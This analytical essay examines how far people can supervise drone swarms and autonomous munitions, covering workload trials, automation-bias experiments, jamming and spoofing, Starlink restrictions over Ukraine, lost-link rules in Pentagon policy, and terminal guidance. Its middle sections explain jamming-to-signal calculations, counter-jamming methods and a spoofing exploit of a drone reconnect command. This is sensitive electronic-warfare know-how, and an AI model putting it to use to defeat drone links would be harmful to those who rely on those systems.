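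Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. The scale ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes they also asked the commander to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue. Over 12 shifts, four of them entirely simulated because of rain, about 3 percent of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload. During the busiest 35 minutes, with visitors watching, the share rose to 16 percent.

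Commanders' workload depended less on the number of vehicles than on whether the system worked. The longest continuous period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came while a commander was struggling with network and software faults and had only about 30 simulated vehicles to command. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 working at once, and the estimated workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

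The evidence for 100 real vehicles is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. On the last day, the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

The workload score is also incomplete. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from average values in a model of a different task, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander. Even a perfect score would measure strain, not whether the commander would have caught a mistake.

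The fan-out formula helps to explain why commanders directed so many vehicles in groups. At ten seconds per interaction, a commander who dealt with 100 vehicles individually would need each to work alone for 16 and a half minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Commanders started the phases of a prepared plan and issued "tactics", such as surveying a building. Software usually chose which vehicles to send, and the vehicles planned their own routes. As Adams told DroneDJ, the commanders "weren't physically driving each individual vehicle."

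The commander also did not have to recognise targets. DARPA marked them with printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could read easily, and the software looked up what each tag stood for. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. The commander decided where groups should go and what they should do there, but had very little ability to check independently whether a "hostile" really was one.

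The commanders had most trouble picking out individual vehicles. One called this tedious and "error prone", and said it left no attention for anything else. On another occasion the position data lagged by at least half a minute, and the commander said, "We were flying blind." An operator who wants to stop one bad strike needs to find one machine among many and know where it is now, which is what these commanders found hardest.

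Other people also shared the work, so "one person, 100 robots" leaves out most of the crew. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, technicians changed batteries, and a team leader passed instructions to the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which also came out of OFFSET, divides the job into five roles, with separate ones for the commander and the swarm's operator.

### Ratios in recent trials

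The publicly reported ratios are much lower in tests with live warheads. On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used three armed drones to hit three targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Auterion, which supplied the software, called it a global first. American service members carried out the test, according to Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. In the US Army's Altius tests later that year, one user managed two or three munitions in flight.

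China's state broadcaster gave a far higher number in January 2026, when it showed a test by a military university and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). One soldier may well be able to launch a swarm that size and direct its movements, but it would be a much larger claim that the soldier could also judge what each drone was about to attack.

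Ratios of drones to operators are hard to compare even within one trial. In 2022 the British Army tested one system in which the operator tasked four drones individually, and another in which the operator set autonomous missions for six. The second operator had more drones but may have had less to do. Analysts at RUSI, a British defence think tank, prefer to call today's swarms "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". They note that nobody has used swarms at a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

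### Trusting the machine's advice

A supervisor may be able to cope with more machines if software recommends what to do and the supervisor only has to approve it. The danger is automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's recommendation. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Recent experiments suggest that military personnel are less prone to automation bias than many critics fear, at least when they have time to consider a single recommendation.

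In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022.

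Those percentages understate the bias because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for factors such as skill and knowledge of AI. They suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but cannot prove it. The civilians had scored only 52 percent during practice, about as well as guessing, while the cadets had scored 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment may not fully account for this gap in skill.

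By the paper's count, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted people who agreed with the AI from the start as rejecting its advice.

A larger study found more direct evidence of aversion. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received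 more detail about the intelligence. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Neither experiment had participants supervise a swarm or work under fire, the conditions that worry critics most. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An operator who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row may look less carefully at the next one. The Patriot shootings illustrate the danger of crews trusting the computer too much. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as the opposite case. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

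Better judgement by individual operators would not solve every problem. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A related argument in War on the Rocks (2026) is that software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. For example, an operator who carefully checks three proposed targets cannot assess a target that the software left out.

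### Does setting the goals count as control?

Even if nobody can attend to 100 weapons individually, a commander can still set the swarm's goal, area, time limit and permitted targets. Militaries and their critics disagree about whether that amounts to control of each strike.

In a June 2026 trial on Salisbury Plain, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drone swarms that then picked out targets autonomously, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). The British Army's *Strength in swarms* reports that the trial team compared setting a swarm's rules to giving a soldier orders, and stressed that people remain responsible for what happens.

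*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops a fuller version of this view. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous systems, after testing them at length in simulation and exercises. These resemble the advance care directives that patients sign to tell doctors what to do if the patients can no longer decide for themselves. Writing the directives days before an attack gives commanders time to deliberate properly, which they would not have with five seconds per target. Devitt argues that commanders can remain responsible through command, without constant direct control. She leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough for this to work.

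By Devitt's summary, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants more, including effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A weakness in the comparison with a soldier supports the Red Cross's position. A soldier ordered to clear a building can see that its occupants are surrendering and hold fire, even if the officer never mentioned surrender. A swarm will hold fire only if its designers foresaw a surrender and its sensors can recognise one.

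A commander's control over each strike depends largely on how many possible targets the mission's limits leave. If a commander sends a swarm against the only radar on an island, approving the mission is nearly the same as approving the strike. If the order is to destroy any armoured vehicle in a district, the commander has approved a policy, and software selects which vehicles to strike.

One person can approve every strike by a large swarm as long as strikes are rare. They could send out 100 drones to search and personally approve attacks on the three targets the drones find. The same person could not meaningfully approve 100 strikes in five minutes, which would leave three seconds for each. An army that promises human approval of every strike therefore has to attack more slowly or assign more people to approve strikes.

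## How does jamming cut the link, and how is the link kept open?

An army can have enough people to approve every strike and still lose control of its weapons if the radio links fail. Jamming blocks a radio signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both armies in Ukraine use these techniques against drones, so both have had to find ways to keep their own operators connected.

### Three signals

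A remotely piloted drone usually depends on three radio signals. A command link carries the operator's instructions to the drone, and a return link carries video and other sensor data back. The drone also calculates its position from satellite navigation signals, such as GPS.

A jammer has to overpower a signal where it is received. The drone receives commands and satellite navigation signals, while the operator's antenna, which may be many kilometres away, receives the video. A jammer can therefore cut one signal and leave another untouched.

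Reach-back needs both the command link and the video. An operator who loses the command link can still watch but can't control the system, and one who loses the video has to give orders without seeing their effect. For the pilot of a first-person-view drone, losing the video usually ends control. For this reason, Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, calls video transmission an acute vulnerability for both sides.

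Losing satellite navigation is less serious for a pilot with a clear video feed, who can follow roads and rivers. It is more serious over open sea, or for a weapon whose software enforces its commander's limits. Software that must keep a munition inside a box 20 kilometres wide, for example, needs the munition's position. Without satellites, the munition can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error grows with time.

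### How strong does the noise have to be?

The basic method is to find the frequencies an operator is using and broadcast a stronger signal on them, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains. Engineers compare the two signals with the jamming-to-signal ratio. In its simplest form, for the command link, it is:

J/S = (PJ/PT) × (RT/RJ)²

PJ and PT are the effective transmitted powers of the jammer and the operator, and RJ and RT are their distances from the drone's receiver. The formula squares the distances because a radio wave spreads out as it travels, so a signal from twice as far away arrives at a quarter of the strength.

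Suppose an operator transmits 1 watt from 10 kilometres away, and a jammer transmits 10 watts from 5 kilometres away. The jammer has ten times the power, and being half as far away gives it another factor of four, so J/S is 40, or about 16 decibels (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). If the drone's antenna picks up signals from the operator's direction 20 decibels (100 times) better than signals from the jammer's, J/S drops to 0.4, or about −4 decibels, and the operator's signal is now stronger.

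The link can fail above or below a ratio of 1, depending on the radio. Some radios can pick a known pattern out of much stronger noise, while others fail well before the noise matches the signal. The formula assumes a clear line of sight and two transmitters on the same frequencies. A hill between the jammer and the drone could matter more than the power of either transmitter.

The ratio rises as the drone nears a target that has its own jammer. When the same drone is 14 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer, J/S is 1,960, or about 33 decibels. Even with the better antenna, the noise is almost 20 times as strong as the signal. The link may therefore work for most of the flight and fail in the last kilometre, when the operator has the best view of the target and the last chance to call off the attack. This is one reason armies want software that can finish the attack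 without the link.

### Imitating the operator

In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone's signal to a song. The crudest way to jam it is to play something else through a bigger speaker, but a listener who knows the song might still catch the words. To jam a song by Eminem, Secret would instead play a second rapper at the same speed, which makes the two voices hard to separate.

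Secret's unit went further than jamming and spoofed Russian drones, sending them false commands while posing as their operators. For a time it exploited a command that told a drone to reconnect. The drone dropped its real controller, failed to find it again and fell to the ground.

A drone that receives a false navigation signal, known as spoofing, may keep flying normally but towards the wrong place, possibly across a border. The operator may find this harder to notice than jamming, which usually breaks up the picture or triggers a warning on the screen. A spoofed drone can send a plausible position over a working link, so its operator may approve a strike without realising that the position on the map is wrong.

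Spoofing is also harder, because the false signal must match the format of the real one, and encryption can make that impractical. Schwennesen found Russian forces far more effective at jamming with broadband noise than at systematic spoofing. He was describing cheap drones built from commercial parts, which should be among the easier ones to spoof.

### How many drones does jamming stop?

The published figures vary greatly and measure different things. The highest comes from Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps, which claimed in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) to suppress "up to 95%" of enemy drones. The post honoured electronic-warfare specialists on their annual day and gave no method, and "up to" could describe the corps' best week rather than its usual rate.

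Another Ukrainian officer, Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, was much gloomier. In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, Shutyi, who commands an electronic-warfare company, described jammers struggling to keep up with new drones. He stressed the arrival in 2025 of drones controlled through a cable, which a jammer cannot affect. The two accounts are compatible if the corps counted only radio-controlled drones, but it did not say so.

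An older figure concerns Russia's Shahed-type drones, which fly long distances to attack cities and power stations. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* reports an estimate from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, for a two-month period, apparently in late 2024. The "lost" count may include drones that disappeared for other reasons, such as engine failure. Most Shaheds at that time flew to preset coordinates, so the figure probably reflects disrupted satellite navigation more than lost operator links.

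Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's finding that only about 10 percent of Ukrainian strike drones got through Russian air defences to their targets. RUSI also obtained Ukrainian military data on GMLRS, an American guided rocket that steers by satellite and motion sensors. Its hit rate fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025. Jamming contributed, but Russian crews also learned to shoot the rockets down, and the data do not separate the two causes. Nobody steers a GMLRS rocket after launch, so its decline is evidence about navigation and air defence, not about operators losing contact.

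Counts of lost drones also leave out those that jammers keep away. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment, and the later paths bent around the unit's position. A detour uses up range and may put a target out of reach.

None of these figures isolates the effect of Russian jamming on Ukraine's own first-person-view drones. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of these drones a year by 2025. At that rate, every 1% lost to jamming would be 45,000 drones a year.

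### Hopping, aiming and relaying

A radio that hops between frequencies is harder to jam. The operator's transmitter and the drone's receiver switch channels together, many times a second, in a shared sequence. A jammer that cannot predict the next channel has to cover them all. If the 10-watt jammer in the example spreads its power evenly over 50 channels, only 0.2 watts falls on the channel in use, and J/S drops from 40 to 0.8. Hopping needs a wide band of frequencies, which may be scarce where hundreds of other radios are operating. The sequence also has to stay secret. Schwennesen notes that the cheap commercial systems hop in a predictable pattern, which in theory lets an enemy imitate them.

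The directional antenna in the example needs no extra frequencies, but something has to keep it pointing the right way while the drone turns and banks. It also adds weight to a small aircraft, and it helps little if the jammer and the operator are in nearly the same direction from the drone.

A relay instead shortens the distance the signal travels to reach the drone. If a second drone repeats the operator's signal with 1 watt from 1 kilometre away, J/S falls to 0.4, the same improvement as the antenna gave. But the army must build and fly the relay, protect its link to the operator, and accept that shooting down the relay may disconnect several other drones. A mesh network reduces that last risk by letting every drone pass messages to its neighbours, so a signal can take another route if one drone is lost.

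Russia has put mesh networks inside long-range attack drones and uses them for precision strikes on Kyiv, as Moroziuk reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026). Some of these drones carry the kind of camera that was once mostly limited to small drones at the front. A working network can therefore give a person some control over a long-range attack, which makes the drone more dangerous to Kyiv but also easier to supervise. Without the network, the drone would just fly to its coordinates.

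Each of these methods invites a response. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk.

### A cable that nobody can jam

Many units in Ukraine no longer rely on radio for short flights. They fly fibre-optic drones, which unwind a cable as thin as fishing line behind them. Pulses of light carry commands to the drone and high-resolution video back, which makes the drone immune to jamming and harder to detect, according to the British military outlet Forces News. If the cable holds, the pilot can see clearly and send commands until impact, and so can supervise the attack better than radio could guarantee near a jammer.

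Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Other Ukrainian forces may have a different mix, and the figure does not measure the share of successful strikes.

Russian forces have also begun using more Molniya attack drones controlled by fibre-optic cable in several areas, according to a 19 November warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. The warning, reported in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), includes no count.

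The cable limits how far the drone can go. A Ukrainian maker, Ptashka, has shown a drone that it says carries a 50-kilometre spool, and a Chinese company sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia, according to Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*. The sale of a reel is weak evidence that a drone can use its full length in combat. A longer spool weighs more, leaving less capacity for batteries and explosives, and trees, buildings and passing vehicles can break the cable. Ukraine has also deployed a fence-like device that snags and cuts cables, as Chapple describes in *'Smart Barbed Wire'*.

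Fibre also does little to help an army that wants one person to control many drones, because each drone would trail its own cable over the same ground. So far, fibre has mainly been used to connect one pilot to one drone.

### Links through space

A satellite link lets an operator control a drone far beyond the horizon. The drone's antenna points at the sky, so it picks up less of the signal from a jammer on the ground. The most widely used network is Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs with close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit. Ukraine's First Corps Azov extended the reach of its mid-range strike drones to as much as 240 kilometres by fitting them with Starlink terminals, according to Altman (2026) in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*. Altman adds that Russia is working on ways to jam the signals.

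The larger drawback is dependence on whoever runs the satellites. During a US Navy test in August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour, although nobody was attacking the network. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link, describes the incident based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

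A shared network makes it more likely that a whole fleet will lose contact at once. If 24 boats had independent links that were each down 1 percent of the time, all 24 would almost never be disconnected together. If they shared a network and a fault took it down 1 percent of the time, all of them would be disconnected for that time.

The Navy also had connection problems when there was no global outage. In tests in April 2025, Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. The Navy's safety report described "limitations under multiple-vehicle load", although it also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In another series of tests that summer, connections dropped intermittently for reasons that were not immediately clear. Giving each operator more machines may therefore strain the link as well as the operator.

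Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That judgment is reasonable if a disconnected boat merely drifts, but less so for a weapon that cannot stop without its operator.

### The speed limits over Ukraine

SpaceX can also restrict the service deliberately. Earlier in the war it refused Ukraine access for operations in the Black Sea near Russian-occupied Crimea, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also unexpectedly switched off access for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory, according to Reuters reporting that Marine Link cites. The company later acted against Russian forces, which had been fitting unregistered Starlink terminals to drones for longer range and resistance to jamming, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In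 Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks*, citing a Ukrainian defence ministry website, reports that in early 2026 SpaceX imposed a speed limit of 75 kilometres an hour on terminals over Ukraine. Such a limit disconnects fast drones but not terminals in trenches.

Ukraine and SpaceX then introduced a list of authorised terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. The trade site DroneXL (2026) dates the switch to 5 February and reported the same day that Russian command had collapsed in multiple sectors. Such an early claim deserves some caution, but other sources also report that the cut-off badly disrupted Russian communications.

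Ukraine's own fast drones kept their links through special military accounts on Starshield, SpaceX's more secure service for governments. On the night of 14 October 2026, those links began to fail too. Drones lost contact at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The next day, the cutoff speed rose to 160 kilometres an hour.

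The commander of one Ukrainian drone regiment said that the shutdown lasted only a day but that his unit lost drones and some missions failed (Daily Herald, *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces*, 2026). Others counted ten days, until the defence ministry announced on 24 October that the limits were gone (Ravid, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, 2026). Both accounts may be right, because once the speed threshold reached 160, slower drones could work normally while fast interceptors could not.

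It is still unclear who ordered the restriction. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

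Musk at first said that the US government decides any limits on Starshield. After full speed returned, he wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced" its terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops used for drone strikes, according to *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026). His later statement makes an accident less likely, as does the cap settling at a round 100 miles an hour, but someone in Washington could still have asked for the cap.

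In November President Volodymyr Zelensky said the same cap was back. SpaceX told Altman that this was false and nothing had changed. Two Ukrainian soldiers contradicted SpaceX in Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026), published on 16 November. By 27 November, military sources were saying that the cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026). If they are right, the cap should hamper strikes behind Russian lines more than the defence of Ukrainian cities.

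Zelensky, however, blamed the speed cap for successful Russian attacks on electrical substations. He said operators lose control of interceptors that fly faster than 160 kilometres an hour, so the interceptors cannot catch Russia's jet-powered drones.

The measured effect in October was small. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent, according to ISW's figures in NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). A change of three points could have other causes, such as weather or the number of drones Russia launched. It is also weak evidence of the effect in November, when Russia was launching far more of them.

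Location matters as well as speed. Militarnyi reports that Starlink has never been available to Ukrainian forces over Russia itself. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that Ukraine sought Trump's help in the summer to get permission to use it against targets there. A drone that depended on Starlink would therefore lose contact with its operator when it crossed into Russia, where a mistaken strike could be most provocative.

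Ukraine is developing its own satellite network, but Altman reports that even Ukrainian officials admit it will not come close to replacing SpaceX's.

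## What does the machine do when the link is gone?

Someone has to decide before launch what an uncrewed system will do if its link fails, because nobody can instruct it once the link is gone. Links can fail even without enemy jamming. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Bondar explains that hills and buildings can cut a drone off from its pilot. She also cites Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who said Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones.

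A drone usually detects a lost link with a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives from the operator. If the timer runs out, the drone begins a preset response. A short limit may make the drone abandon its mission after passing behind a row of trees, but a longer limit lets it fly unsupervised for longer. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers about 140 metres in five seconds.

### From turning back to hunting

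A drone that returns home leaves every further decision to people. If the operator had already approved a strike, the approval lapses and someone must decide again on the next flight. To return, the drone has to know where it is and have enough energy left for the trip. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for ISW (Stepanenko, 2025), in May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mothership" that can carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres but can return only from missions within 100 kilometres. A one-way munition may have no means of landing.

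A drone can also circle, or climb to regain a line of sight, and keep trying to reconnect. The operator still makes the decision, but later, when the target may have gone. While it waits, the drone drains its battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot at it. Its designers also have to specify what it does if it can't reconnect.

VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, can keep a drone moving when jamming weakens its link. The pilot's screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link deteriorates, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed the jammer. The pilot can then look for a target as usual, so a person still chooses the target, provided that the link comes back.

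Landing or self-destructing on the spot also prevents an attack that nobody approved, but the operator does not choose where the drone comes down. It may end up among civilians with a live warhead, or the enemy may recover it. VGI-9 requires a PIN code before each mission, so a captor without the code cannot use its targeting function.

If the drone instead finishes a strike that the operator has approved, the operator has still chosen the target but can no longer call off the strike. How much that matters depends on how long the drone flies alone. CSIS reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in 7 to 11 seconds. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes software that can lock on to a target from 1 kilometre away and operate autonomously at up to 3 kilometres. At the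 same speed, a drone would cover those distances in 36 seconds and nearly two minutes. In two minutes, a driver could abandon the targeted vehicle, or an ambulance could pull up beside it.

The software must also keep tracking the right object. If it loses a truck behind some trees and locks on to a different truck on the other side, it has selected a new target, even though its instruction was only to finish the strike.

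The remaining option is to let the drone search for new targets. The human decision is then reduced to a rule about which types of target to attack, where and when. How well such a rule can replace a person depends on the surroundings. Horowitz suggests that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine working well on a "cleaner" battlefield. He describes a future uncrewed jet that a commander authorises to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. Few other things in the sky look like a bomber. An autonomous tank would meet a much wider variety of situations and targets, so he expects it to need far more human oversight.

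ZIR's software shows why the ground is harder. According to CSIS, the targets it can identify include tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers do drive civilian vehicles, so the category has a military use, but recognising a minivan does not reveal who is inside.

Designers can combine these responses. A drone might circle for three minutes, then head home, then destroy itself if its battery runs low. Observers can judge how much human control remains after the link is lost only if they know the whole sequence and the conditions for each step.

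### The sentence the Pentagon dropped

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 had a lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that if communications were "degraded or lost", the weapon would not select and engage any target or target group that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could therefore return, wait, land or finish an approved strike, but it could not look for something else to attack.

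The department could still field a weapon that broke the rule, but the weapon lost its exemption from senior review and needed the approval of three top officials. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. If that was right, every semi-autonomous weapon on an American drone up to then was supposed to comply with the rule on lost links.

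The Department of Defense left the sentence out of the 2023 version, but other provisions still cover part of it. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs senior review, and a drone designed to start hunting for targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode. The rule that a weapon must complete an engagement within the intended time and area also remains, and a weapon without a link that cannot do so must break off. This rule limits how long and where the weapon may fight, but does not by itself prevent it from choosing a new target within those limits.

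In 2012 the department required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous drone would not pick new targets after losing contact. Since 2023 the exemption from senior review has depended on whether the department intends the weapon to have an autonomous mode. This difference between design and intention matters if, for example, a munition loses its link and its lock at the same moment and its recognition software selects the next truck. If nobody intended this, the munition could still qualify as semi-autonomous. Testing under the general rules should catch the fault, since the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but the testers no longer have a specific rule against it.

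The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. The change attracted little notice. Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and objected to the removal of several references to "control", but did not mention the rule on lost links.

The department also widened an exemption, which makes lost links more important. In 2012, operator-supervised weapons could skip senior review only if they defended staffed installations or crewed platforms. On a crewed ship, the operator can stand a few metres from the gun's controls. The 2023 version added weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the override may depend entirely on a radio or satellite link. By definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even if the system fails,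 and the department counts jamming as a cause of failure. Together, the two definitions seem to require that the weapon stop firing by itself when it loses contact, but it would be safer for the department to state this explicitly.

The version that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could do that, but the Pentagon has not published it. The president's memorandum reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the Pentagon may not want to restore a stricter rule. The Senate committee's draft provisions on termination and fail-safes could require something similar if they become law.

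### Four weapons out of contact

Early versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security. The operator largely flew the munition until the final dive, so a person normally saw the target shortly before impact. Continuing the attack without the link would have satisfied the 2012 rule, because the operator had already chosen the target.

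Operation Spiderweb left more decisions to software. In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups, but each drone could adjust its course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. A drone that lost contact might therefore have chosen which aircraft in a row to hit. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drones could still be called "semi-autonomous" because a person had selected the group. Delegating the choice was also fairly safe in this setting, because parked aircraft do not scatter as tanks do and a military airfield has few civilian objects that resemble a bomber.

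Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition. In their 2026 paper for CSIS, Bondar and Mande consider it the closest anyone has come to full autonomy.

Stepanenko describes a similar Russian drone, possibly the same one, without naming it. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist reported a group of six on 18 May 2025. Their wings were different colours so that the drones could recognise one another by sight. Each reportedly carried a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres, navigated by comparing its camera images with the terrain, and did not need human authorisation for the final strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups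 of two to six.

That would be a substantial trial of autonomous target selection, though the accounts come from the side under attack. Investigators can find a camera, a processor and recognition software in a wreck, but they may not be able to tell whether the crew had also loaded the position of a particular target. A drone that could choose its own targets might have been given preset ones on some missions.

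It is also unclear what the Kargu-2 drone does without a data link. In its 2021 report, the UN panel of experts on Libya called it a lethal autonomous weapon and described a "fire, forget and find" capability that needed no data link to an operator. "Find" implies that the drone searched for its own targets. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a person is meant to control the strikes.

Neither account settles what happened. STM can explain how customers are supposed to use the drone, but fighters in Libya may have used it differently. A strike without a data link also does not establish that the drone chose its own target, because an operator could have picked out a truck, approved the attack and then lost contact. Flight logs or testimony from the operators could show whether a person chose the target.

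### How well does terminal guidance work?

Terminal guidance is software that steers a munition over the last stretch to its target without the operator's help. With VGI-9, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and activates the lock. The software then takes over the approach and continues it even if the link is lost. While the link works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

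Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small first-person-view drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50 percent. Its study reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80. A unit can then often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

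According to the study's summary, this makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a unit with a starting success rate of 20 percent. A unit that starts at 10 percent would improve seven- or eightfold. But a pilot who already succeeds half the time would improve by only two-fifths, from 50 to 70 percent. The software may therefore help novices more than experts. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

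These are rough estimates from interviews, some with companies that sell the software. Units may also have saved their better drones for easier targets. The standard of success is fairly loose, since operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily a vulnerable part of it. The hit rate does not measure how often the drone struck something the pilot had not chosen.

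Stepanenko's June 2025 report is much less favourable. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting close enough to a target, following a moving one and recognising anything from 500 metres away. In Bondar's study, by contrast, software recognises targets in combat from an average of 1 kilometre. The makers of VGI-9 and ZIR presumably have better cameras or software than that manufacturer did, or describe better conditions.

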